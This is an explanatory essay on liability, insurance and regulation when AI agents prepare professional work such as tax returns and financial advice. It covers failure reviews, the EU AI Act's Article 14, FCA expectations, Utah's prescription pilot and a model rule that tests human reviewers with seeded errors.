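### Who pays when an agent errs

Suppose an advisory firm's AI agent prepares bad advice, an adviser approves it and the client loses £250,000. The client will normally sue the firm, because the contract is with the firm, not the agent's supplier. An employed adviser rarely pays the damages personally, but may still face discipline.

The firm can then try to recover money from the supplier. Software contracts commonly promise little about the accuracy of output and cap the supplier's liability, often at a year's fees. English courts can strike down an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but a firm that negotiated its contract with good advice will find it hard to complain. If the fees are £40,000 a year and the firm's insurance has an excess of £20,000, the loss might fall like this:

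| Who bears the loss | If the insurance covers it | If the insurance excludes AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, at most | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Insurer | £190,000 | Nothing |
| Firm | £20,000 | £210,000 |

The supplier pays even that much only if the firm can prove a breach of contract, and the supplier may argue that the firm chose the agent's permissions. So before buying, the firm should ask for a higher cap on the supplier's liability for actions outside those permissions, and for help in any investigation. The insurer Chubb also advises businesses to strengthen their contracts with AI suppliers, and to record who is responsible for AI before they renew their cover.

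### What insurers changed in 2026

Most older insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered its errors by default. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the American law firm Fenwick, describes how insurers are ending this. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard American policy forms introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability insurance. That insurance covers injury and property damage, so the exclusion matters less for claims over bad advice.

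Changes to technology companies' professional liability policies are more relevant. Some insurers decline to cover AI output, while others cover only named AI risks, which may not include the one that occurs. Some have also raised premiums or asked more questions. Because insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, a firm with several policies could find that none covers a particular failure.

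English solicitors have more protection. The SRA's minimum terms list the only exclusions an insurer may apply to solicitors' compulsory professional indemnity insurance, and the list has no general exclusion for AI. Insurers do not have to offer the same terms on any extra cover a firm buys.

Insurers can still ask firms about their use of AI. *AI is now a question on your PII proposal form*, in Today's Conveyancer, reports that they ask where firms use it, what policies govern it and whether staff have had training. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* recommends asking whether a firm uses AI for routine administration or to support professional advice. One firm owner who spoke to the Law Gazette "couldn't believe the number of questions" on the renewal form.

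A firm's answers on an insurance proposal form may soon be out of date. Firms typically submit a full form only every three years, with shorter declarations in between, according to Today's Conveyancer. In April 2026, 44% of firms chose policies of more than 12 months, according to figures from the broker Howden quoted in the Law Gazette. A supplier could replace the model behind an agent several times in that period.

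Insurers don't yet seem to charge firms less for careful review. They are competing for solicitors' business, and a broker told the Law Gazette that any reductions in premium depend on a firm's past claims and its current rate. Past claims are a poor guide to the risk from an agent that the firm bought last month. An insurer would learn more by asking what share of planted errors the firm's reviewers find.

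The old insurance question of whether to treat many similar errors as one claim also matters more when agents do the work. Suppose an agent repeats a mistake in 500 tax returns and each client loses £2,000, a total of £1 million. If the excess is £5,000 per claim and the policy treats the losses as separate claims, the insurer pays nothing. If it treats them as one claim, the insurer pays £995,000. With larger losses, a single claim can leave the firm worse off, because the total may exceed the policy's limit per claim. A firm should settle this wording before it lets an agent handle hundreds of similar files.

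### How to review a failure

After a failure, a firm should take four steps in order:

1. **Contain it.** Stop the agent from doing that task, find out what it has already sent or filed, and search other files for the same fault. Preserve every log and draft. The barrister in *Ayinde* deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so the court could not use it to trace the fakes.
2. **Notify people.** Tell the client, anyone else who is relying on the work, the insurer and, if the failure is serious, the regulator. Contact the insurer at once, because many policies forbid a firm to admit liability without the insurer's consent. That is no reason to hide the facts from the client.
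3. **Reconstruct what happened.** Use records that the agent did not write, and establish what each person could see at the time. Such records cleared the paralegal in *Ayinde*.
4. **Ask whether the reviewer could have caught it.** The test is whether a competent person, with the time and information available, would have found the error.

Accident investigators in aviation and medicine use a similar *substitution test*, asking whether a comparable person in the same position would have done the same. That question is hard to answer fairly because an error looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

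A firm can avoid this problem by testing whether other reviewers find the error. It disguises the file, leaving the error in, and mixes the file with ordinary work for ten competent reviewers who haven't heard about the failure. They get the same amount of time and see the same screen as the original reviewer. If nine find the error, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 60% to 98%, and if only one does, it is about 2% to 40%. Ten reviewers are enough to tell an error that is easy to find from one that is very hard to find, but not to settle cases in between.

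### A careless review and an impossible one

In the fictional tax return, Helen Price knew that her client had a tenant but did not open the February bank statement. Suppose the statement shows another £4,000 of rent. The firm gives ten advisers the disguised file, what the client told Price, and the same 26 minutes she spent on it. Nine open the statement and find the rent.

Price had the time and the information, so the lapse was mainly her fault. The firm shares a little of the blame because its control point excluded receipts below £5,000. If someone finds the error before the tax is due on 31 January, the client can amend the return and lose nothing. A warning and a few weeks of closer checks on Price's work would be proportionate, unless she has made the same mistake before.

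Now suppose one of Price's colleagues has to approve 60 returns a day, which leaves six minutes for each. The agent fails to download a statement from one of a client's two stockbrokers and omits £30,000 of taxable gains. The review screen shows only the documents the agent downloaded. Last year's return mentions the second stockbroker, but only one of the ten test reviewers reads that far in six minutes.

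The firm then gives ten other reviewers the file, a list of the client's accounts and 20 minutes, and eight find the omission. So the main fault lies with whoever set the quota and approved the screen. The firm should compensate the client and lower the quota, and the responsible manager should answer for both decisions. The colleague still owes the client an explanation, but disciplining him would make him a moral crumple zone.

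His position is weaker if he knew that six minutes was too short and kept signing without telling anyone. But if the firm punishes people for raising such problems, it can hardly complain that he kept quiet. Lack of money doesn't excuse the firm's leaders either. In *Ayinde*, the High Court accepted that the law centre was an overstretched charity doing important work, but still referred its chief executive to the regulator.

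## Write a regulatory requirement for human assurance

Discipline and damages come after a client has lost something. A regulator can also set conditions that a firm must meet before its AI agents do professional work. It is hard to write conditions that a firm can't satisfy with a signature alone.

### Four kinds of rule

A rule can require a firm to name a person, follow a process, give people a capability or achieve a measured result.

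| The firm must | What an inspector can check | Main cost | How a firm could comply with nobody in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a person | The register, and whether the person knows they are on it | Almost nothing | Name a junior who approves 200 drafts a day |
| Follow a process | Policies, training records and completed checklists | Staff time and paperwork | Tick every step without opening the client's records |
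| Give people a capability | A live demonstration of opening the sources, rejecting a draft and halting the agent | Better software, training and time for review | Install a stop button that nobody has time to press |
| Achieve a measured result | Test scores, and how the firm produced them | Hours of testing and a supply of realistic errors | Plant easy errors, or review carefully only during tests |

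Most existing rules are of the first two kinds. The Senior Managers regime requires a named person to take reasonable steps, which regulators usually examine only after something has gone wrong. The surveyors' standard is mainly a process rule that requires policies and risk registers. Both kinds of rule are easy to inspect, but a firm could pass both inspections while its reviewers missed most errors.

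A measured result is harder to fake than the other kinds, but it can't replace them, because a client harmed by a missed error still needs a named person to explain it.

### A measured rule from cancer screening

American law has long set measurable standards for people who read cervical smears. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories were rushing this work and missing cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the following year.

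Under the regulations, everyone who examines smears takes an annual test on ten slides and must score at least 90%. Someone who fails twice needs extra training, and colleagues must re-examine their slides until they pass a 20-slide test. After a third failure, they must stop examining smears until they have had at least 35 hours of further education and passed another test.

The regulations also limit each person to 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, and require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative. The law combines a detection test, a workload limit and a form of re-performance, and a rule for agent work would need something close to this combination.

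The test is weak. If each slide were scored simply as right or wrong, someone who gets 95% of slides right would fail about 9% of the time, and someone who gets only 80% right would pass about 38% of the time. Candidates also know they are taking a test, and they have up to two hours for ten slides, or 12 minutes each. Someone working at the workload limit has less than five minutes per slide in an eight-hour day. A good score therefore shows that someone is able to find abnormal cells, but doesn't show how reliably they find them in routine work.

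### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is probably the best-known attempt to require a capability. It covers high-risk systems, such as AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, and mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The listed risks do not include a client's purely financial loss.

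Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify ones for the customer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do. An inspector could look for the following evidence, though the Act doesn't prescribe it:

| Clause | What people must be able to do | Useful evidence |
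|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally | Reviewers can describe its common errors and recognise new ones |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Results from seeded errors |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Reviewers explain what sample outputs do and don't establish |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Past rejections, and what happened to the people who made them |
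| 4(e) | Intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | A live test while the agent is in the middle of a task |

Clause 4(b) is the weakest, because people can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. A firm could meet the wording with a training video, but training in how to evaluate AI output did not stop wrong advice from lowering the Pakistani doctors' scores.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate. The paragraph doesn't set how many false matches the two people must catch, and they may make the same mistake if they look at the same poor photograph.

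Article 14 also leaves a gap between the provider and the firm that uses the system. A provider could supply an excellent review screen to a firm that gives its reviewers six minutes per file. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring the firm to assign competent people, but it doesn't require evidence that those people find errors.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and a year later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Regulators therefore have no experience of enforcing Article 14, and nobody can yet say whether it improves oversight.

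### When human involvement is meaningful

In UK data protection law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For significant decisions of this kind, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them contest it.

In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, says reviewers must actively check the AI's recommendation, weigh it against other information and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated.

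This is a better standard than a named signature because it depends on what the reviewer did. But frequent agreement is as ambiguous as a low override rate. A lender whose reviewer agrees with 99% of an agent's loan decisions could show that the other 1% were sensible corrections, or test the reviewer with some files that contain known errors.

The law also gives firms a reason to exaggerate how much their reviewers do. A lender avoids the extra duties for automated decisions if it persuades the ICO that its reviewers are meaningfully involved. Because the lender benefits from that claim, it should have to prove it. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the ICO is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which could specify what proof is enough. The code would still cover only decisions about individuals that use their personal data, so it wouldn't apply to most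 audits or commercial contracts.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. It says people should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and organisations should train them to recognise common failures and check regularly that their oversight works.

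With that last step, the framework comes closer than Article 14 does to a measured result. But it is voluntary and sets no detection rate. A firm could check its oversight by counting approvals and still follow the advice as it understood it.

### The FCA's reliance on existing rules

The FCA has decided not to write special rules for AI. It describes itself as "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused", according to Out-Law News' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises*. It applies the Senior Managers regime and the Consumer Duty to AI. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers and to support their financial objectives.

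Ropes & Gray reports that the Treasury Committee criticised this in January 2026 as a "wait-and-see" approach and said regulators were "not doing enough". The committee wanted practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA launched the Mills Review the same month. Covington's *UK financial services regulators approach to artificial intelligence in 2026* (2026) notes that the FCA asked how the Senior Managers regime would work when AI does things that people used to oversee directly.

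Mills reported in July with seven recommendations, which A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* summarises. Three of them matter most for human assurance:

- The FCA should clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, and expect stronger evidence of outcomes and control (recommendation 3).
- It should build its own ability to test AI systems, so that it doesn't depend on what firms and suppliers report (recommendation 4).
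- It should develop a framework for authorising and identifying agents and holding them accountable, with standards for proving control and clear rules on liability (recommendation 5).

Such a framework would have to trace each agent's actions to a person or firm. Mills also wants the FCA to review which AI services fall outside its remit, coordinate better with other regulators, use agents in its own supervision, and develop a free AI service to help consumers with their finances.

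His discussion of liability shows how human approval can serve a purpose other than finding errors. A firm that doesn't know who would pay for a mistake by a customer's agent will probably require the customer to confirm every step. The confirmations may settle who bears the loss, but customers who click through twenty of them are unlikely to check each one.

There are good reasons to keep the existing rules. A&O Shearman reports that no firm told the review the accountability model for senior managers should change. Mills thinks personal accountability could stop firms from treating fines as an ordinary cost during a race to adopt AI. But Ropes & Gray reports that some firms have held back from using third-party tools because they are unsure who is responsible for them.

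Another weakness of relying on outcomes is that bad pension advice, for example, may come to light only after a firm has given it to thousands of people. Freshfields (2026) reports that consumer demand for AI seems strongest in areas such as debt advice, pensions and investments, and that one in five UK adults is open to letting AI make decisions.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, testing programmes and talks with industry. The guidance concentrates on consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA also warns firms against relying too heavily on AI suppliers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*).

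Lawyers quickly questioned whether this was the clarity the Treasury Committee had wanted. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the findings explained little about what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Other lawyers expect enforcement, and Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports their warnings that the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 firms. If both views are right, firms could face action over standards they found hard to interpret.

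The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers stay responsible whether they build an agent or buy one. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and what controls it needs in real time and under stress. Firms should also prepare for customers who send their own agents, for example by working out what each agent has permission to do. The FCA plans a "policy sprint" on agents with firms and technology companies.

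In terms of the four kinds of rule, the FCA requires a named person and some capability. A bank could meet the November expectations by giving an inspector its reviewers' detection rates, but none of the expectations Albu describes requires it to measure them.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried reducing human review after a fixed number of cases. In January 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The state ran the pilot under a programme that can relax existing rules for an approved trial.

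The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes some riskier groups, such as pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections. A patient pays $4 and answers the AI's questions. The AI then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. Under the terms announced at the launch, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI can renew medicines in that class without a doctor approving each one first. The company also obtained malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

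Linking autonomy to evidence about each class of medicine is a good idea, since success with blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of success with antidepressants. But 250 reviews can't show that serious errors are very rare. By the rule of three, if doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, we could be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. If doctors notice only 80% of errors, the limit rises to 1.5%, or 150 errors in 10,000 renewals.

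The main performance figure at the launch came from Doctronic, which had reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Planning urgent care is different work from renewing a prescription, and the AI and the doctors could have agreed on a wrong plan. With a sample of 500, the true rate of disagreement could also be about 2%, rather than the 0.8% observed.

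The pilot's most important result would be how many of the first 250 renewals in each class doctors changed, and why. Counts of completed renewals or satisfied patients don't show this. Any state that copies Utah should announce in advance how many serious corrections would keep a class under review. Otherwise, a system that needed 20 corrections could gain the same freedom as one that needed none.

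### A model requirement

A professional body could adapt the following rule for tax returns. The numbers are illustrative.

> 1. Before an agent starts a type of work, the firm must name a professional who is accountable for it. That person must be able to see the source documents, refuse the work and halt the agent without asking permission.
> 2. The firm must record what the agent may do, what it may not do and when it must stop for a person.
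> 3. The named person must approve each version of the agent for that work after seeing test results. A material change ends the approval.
> 4. Each year, someone outside the review team must test reviewers with seeded errors, including omissions, during ordinary work. Reviewers must find at least 75% of serious errors. If the 95% confidence interval includes 75%, the firm has six months to test further and must meanwhile assume the lowest rate in the interval.
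> 5. The firm must check enough items to ensure that fewer than 0.5% of the returns it submits contain a serious error.
> 6. The firm must keep records, from sources the agent can't alter, of what the agent did and what the reviewer saw and decided. It must keep them for as long as a client could complain or sue.
> 7. An independent examiner must test compliance with clauses 1 to 6 every two years and report to the professional body.
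> 8. The rule expires after three years unless the professional body publishes the results and renews it.

The 75% figure follows from the harm the body is willing to tolerate. If reviewers check every item and never introduce errors of their own, then:

required detection rate = 1 − (tolerated error rate ÷ agent's error rate)

If the agent makes a serious error in 2% of tax returns and the body tolerates 0.5%, reviewers must find 75% of those errors. The body can't derive the tolerated rate from statistics and has to make a judgement about clients' interests. It might accept 0.5% for tax returns, which clients can often correct, but not for pension transfers.

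### The verdict on 48 out of 60

Reviewers at the firm in the earlier example found 48 of 60 planted errors, a detection rate of 80% with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88%. If all the errors were serious, the firm passes when the 75% threshold applies to the estimate but fails when it applies to the lower bound of the interval.

Neither approach works well with 60 errors. Reviewers need to find 45 to pass if the test uses the estimate, or 52 if it uses the lower bound. The table shows how often teams of different quality would pass.

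| Team's true detection rate | Passes on the estimate | Passes on the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% of the time | Less than 1% |
| 80% | 87% | 13% |
| 90% | Over 99% | 86% |

If the regulator uses the estimate, about a quarter of teams with a true rate of 70% will pass when they shouldn't. If it uses the lower bound, most teams with a true rate of 80% will fail despite being good enough. The choice depends on who should bear the risk of an uncertain result. For work that could do serious, permanent harm, the regulator should use the lower bound and so place that risk on the firm, which chose to use the agent and can pay for a larger test. For reminder letters, the estimate is probably enough.

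When the evidence is unclear, clause 4 of the model rule lets the firm continue for six months, but the firm must assume that its reviewers find only 68% of errors. At 60 planted errors a month, it would have 300 results after five months. If its reviewers had found 240 of the errors, the interval would start just above 75% and the firm would pass. A team whose true rate is exactly 80% has only about an even chance of finding that many, so a firm near the threshold would do better to improve its reviews than to rely on more testing.

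This firm has a bigger problem with clause 5. Its reviewers have time to check only 30% of items, so even if they detected 80% of the errors in those items, about 1.5% of the work that reaches clients would be wrong, three times the limit. To meet the limit at that detection rate, the firm would have to check about 94% of items. With a 68% detection rate, it would miss the limit even if it checked everything. This firm could pass a rule that set only a minimum detection rate while most of its agents' errors reached clients.

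### Objections to the requirement

Small firms would find this hardest. A sole practitioner who prepares 1,000 returns a year could add about 40 planted errors without exceeding the share that airports use. If she found 32, the interval for her detection rate would be about 65% to 90%, so a year's testing would leave her in the uncertain range. A shared bank of disguised files would supply the errors, and the professional body could let her combine results over two or three years.

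It could also exempt her if she prepares each return from the client's records herself and uses the agent only to look for mistakes afterwards. Her client would then be relying mainly on her own work, as before. The agent would save her much less time this way, but she could decide whether saving more was worth testing it.

Fixed numbers can outlast the technology they were written for. The American limit of 100 slides assumed that a person examined whole slides. When computers began selecting parts of a slide for people to examine, regulators had to explain that looking only at those parts counted as half a slide. A detection threshold of 75% would also become outdated. If the agent's error rate fell from 2% to 1%, reviewers would need to find only 50% of the errors, instead of 75%, to keep the same standard. The professional body should therefore publish the tolerated error rate and recalculate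 the threshold for each type of work as agents change. The expiry date in clause 8 forces it to review these numbers even if nobody complains.

Firms will also try to do well on the test without doing better work. A firm that can stop testing whenever its score looks good will eventually get a good score by luck, so it should have to set the number of seeded errors in advance. A manager might give reviewers more time during the test period, so the examiner can compare review times on days with and without seeded errors. The examiner should also fail a firm if blind re-performance shows many mistakes in its approved work, even if its test score is good.

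A firm could also exploit Clause 2 by defining the agent's task so narrowly that difficult returns fall outside the tested category, then handling them under a different label. The examiner should start from everything the firm submitted, as with any other record, and check which rule covered each return.

The most serious objection is that compulsory review could make the work worse, because people sometimes overrule an agent that is right. Some financial regulators doubt the value of putting a person in every process. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more.

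The model rule therefore needs an exception. A firm could stop reviewing individual items if blind re-performance showed fewer serious errors in the agent's unreviewed work than in reviewed work, and if the unreviewed work met the limit in clause 5. Clauses 1 to 3 would still apply but clause 4 would not, and the firm would have to keep re-performing a random sample. The exception would be hard to qualify for at low error rates. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of unreviewed returns had serious errors, the firm would have to re-perform about 600 and find none. The exception couldn't apply where the law reserves the decision for a person.

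### Who should set the rule

Professional bodies can recognise a serious error in their field. An accountants' institute can tell a harmless rounding difference from a missing source of income, and can change a threshold without waiting for Parliament. It can also discipline the named person. However, it may be lenient because it depends on members' fees, and it has no power over people outside the profession.

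That second limit matters more as technology companies offer services directly to the public. Companies whose agents arrange borrowing, send payments or make investment decisions for consumers could need financial authorisation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Albu reports the FCA's view that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove that need. Otherwise, a professional body's rule would bind an accountant who uses an agent but not a company that sells the same agent's advice without an accountant.

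The state should therefore set the basic duty for anyone who sells the service. It should require a named person, access to records, an outside examination and evidence that errors stay within a published limit. Professional bodies should set that limit for each type of work, write the seeded errors and run the tests. American cervical screening already works broadly like this. Federal regulations require the annual test and set the pass mark, while the College of American Pathologists, a professional body, runs an approved testing programme.

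Someone also has to check the professional bodies. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Board oversees lawyers' regulators, so it could compare their thresholds and ask why one accepts more errors than another for similar work. Tax advice has no equivalent single regulator, and people who belong to no professional body can sell it, so the government would have to choose who enforced the rule there.

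Before making the requirement compulsory, a regulator could try it on one common task with volunteer firms and publish the detection rates, the costs and the errors that reached clients. Tax returns would suit a first trial better than pension transfers, because a second adviser can usually establish the right answer for a tax return within days.
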